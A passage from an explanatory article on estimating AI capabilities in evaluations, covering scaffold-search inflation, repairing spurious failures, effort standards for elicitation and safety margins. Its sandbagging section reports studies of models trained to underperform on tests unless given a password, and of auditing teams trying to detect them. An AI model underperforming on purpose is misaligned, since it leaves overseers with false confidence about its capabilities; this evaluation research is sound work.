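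A model that scores far below the curve for its compute may have room to improve through better training. The curve doesn't show what a better scaffold or more tools would add, because the leaderboard ran every model through one standard procedure. Zhang, Jin and colleagues also warn that the true ceiling could be higher if some rare training method does consistently better.

An evaluator could apply the same method to one model tested in many scaffolds, but would rarely have enough scaffolds. On average, one scaffold in 50 gives a result above the 98th percentile, and even the Holistic Agent Leaderboard has only two or three on each benchmark.

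### When an estimate is too high

Searching for the best scaffold creates an error in the opposite direction, just as taking the best of several settings does in the ECI. Suppose three scaffolds are equally good with some model, each with a true success rate of 50%, and an evaluator tries each on 100 different tasks. Each score will typically be about 5 points away from 50%, and the evaluator reports the highest. On average the highest of the three is about 54%, although no scaffold is better than 50%. The error grows with the number of scaffolds and shrinks with the number of tasks:

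| Equally good scaffolds tried | Average best score, 100 tasks each | Average best score, 400 tasks each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 54% | 52% |
| 10 | 58% | 54% |
| 30 | 60% | 55% |

If all the scaffolds attempt the same tasks, the inflation is usually smaller, because an easy set of tasks raises every score together. Some inflation remains because each scaffold's score also has random variation of its own. Prompt search is especially prone to this error because trying another thirty prompts takes little effort.

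Evaluators can correct for this by choosing the scaffold on one set of tasks and scoring it on another. METR's development set and UK AISI's rule against leakage both serve this purpose. In the example, the winner averages 50% on fresh tasks, because the luck that made it win doesn't carry over. The score on fresh tasks is a fair estimate for that scaffold, and so a usable lower bound on what the best scaffold could achieve. However, splitting the tasks makes the final score less precise. With only 100 tasks, keeping half for the final score raises the standard error from 5 points to about 7, and leaves fewer tasks for choosing the scaffold.

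Repairing spurious failures can also inflate a score. Suppose a model succeeds in 50 of 100 runs, and a broken tool ends 20 of the others. Under METR's guidelines, evaluators can count those 20 runs as successes, patch them by hand, or fix the tool and run them again. Counting them all as successes is quicker than rerunning them and gives a score of 70%, but it assumes that nothing else would have gone wrong. If the model would have failed half of them anyway, rerunning them would give about 60%.

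When a fine-tuned model shows a capability, it can be unclear whether the model had it before. Training on a few examples may bring out a skill the model already has, but a long training run can teach it a new one. The distinction matters less for risk assessment if the people who might misuse the model could do the same training.

### Models that underperform on purpose

A lower bound can also be very loose if a model does worse in tests than it could. Researchers call this *sandbagging*. To study it safely, they train models to perform poorly except under a condition they control, such as a password in the prompt. They can then compare what an elicitation method recovers with what the model is known to be able to do.

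Greenblatt and colleagues did this with small models on programming, mathematics and other tasks. When the answers were long, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations. When the demonstrations were often wrong, performance stayed lower no matter how many the researchers used.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, some of which underperformed on certain tests, and a second team tried to work out which. The second team classified one model correctly when it wasn't allowed to train the models and two when it was. But training on one correct demonstration from the relevant test restored full performance in every underperforming model.

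The same training sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was holding back. This matters less to an evaluator who only wants to know how capable the model is, because the higher score is more useful either way.

The two studies got different results from training on other tasks. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on demonstrations of one kind of problem also unlocked performance on other kinds. Taylor and colleagues found no such benefit from demonstrations of tests on which the models were already doing their best, probably because there was no underperformance for the training to correct.

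These recoveries may not carry over to a real case. The researchers directly trained the models to underperform, and Taylor and colleagues warn that capabilities could be harder to elicit from a model that underperforms because of its own goals or reasoning. Both of their underperforming models came from one base model, and their tests had clear right answers. Greenblatt and colleagues add that the method may be unreliable without good demonstrations, for instance when the hidden capability exceeds what people can demonstrate.

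### How much effort is enough?

When a team stops finding ways to raise a model's scores, the model may have reached its limit or the team may have run out of ideas. The scores look the same in both cases, so evaluators need some outside standard for when to stop eliciting, and they disagree about what it should be.

METR's standard of a month of work by a small team is based on how much work evaluators can realistically do. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* proposes instead that testers have done enough if they have more labour and skill than the people who might misuse the model. For example, a hundred full-time contractors would probably outnumber all the lone terrorists likely to misuse the model, and each contractor would probably be more skilled. When outside researchers publish a better scaffold, the testers can adopt it and repeat the evaluation.

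This standard works only while the developer controls access to the model. Once the weights are public, anyone can improve the model and the developer can't recall it. Redwood Research doubts that a developer could assemble testers to match the whole machine-learning research community. Even with restricted access, comparing the size of the testing group with that of the attacking group may overstate what the testers can do, because they have to cover many kinds of harm while an attacker can spend months on one. UK AISI tries to allow for such differences by considering the resources of each type of attacker separately.

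In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's safety researchers call it naive to conclude that outsiders can't cause harm with a model just because testers couldn't, since a bad actor may put in much more effort. When they test safeguards, they compensate by giving testers advantages an attacker wouldn't have, such as full knowledge of how the safeguards work.

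More elicitation also carries risk. In the discussion of *We are likely in an AI overhang, and this is bad*, one contributor argues that evaluators must either miss relevant capabilities and create false confidence, or do public work that makes AI systems more capable. Another doubts that the makers of commercial scaffolds could raise SWE-bench scores by much even if they tried. METR's finding that Claude Code did no better than a plain loop supports that doubt for software tasks, but it is weak evidence about areas where nobody has made a comparable effort.

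Outsiders usually can't tell which standard a developer has adopted. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies' published safety policies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for risk analysis and evaluation, a broader category than elicitation, was 17%.

METR's example protocol adds a safety margin to the measured score to cover the remaining uncertainty. The size of the margin should depend on which past gain the evaluator expects to see again. Suppose a model solves 30% of a set of dangerous tasks, and its developer has promised extra safeguards once it solves 50%. A gain like the one from METR's own work on GPT-4 would take the model to 38%. A gain as large in log-odds as the one Claude 3.5 Sonnet got from the best public scaffold would take it to 59%.
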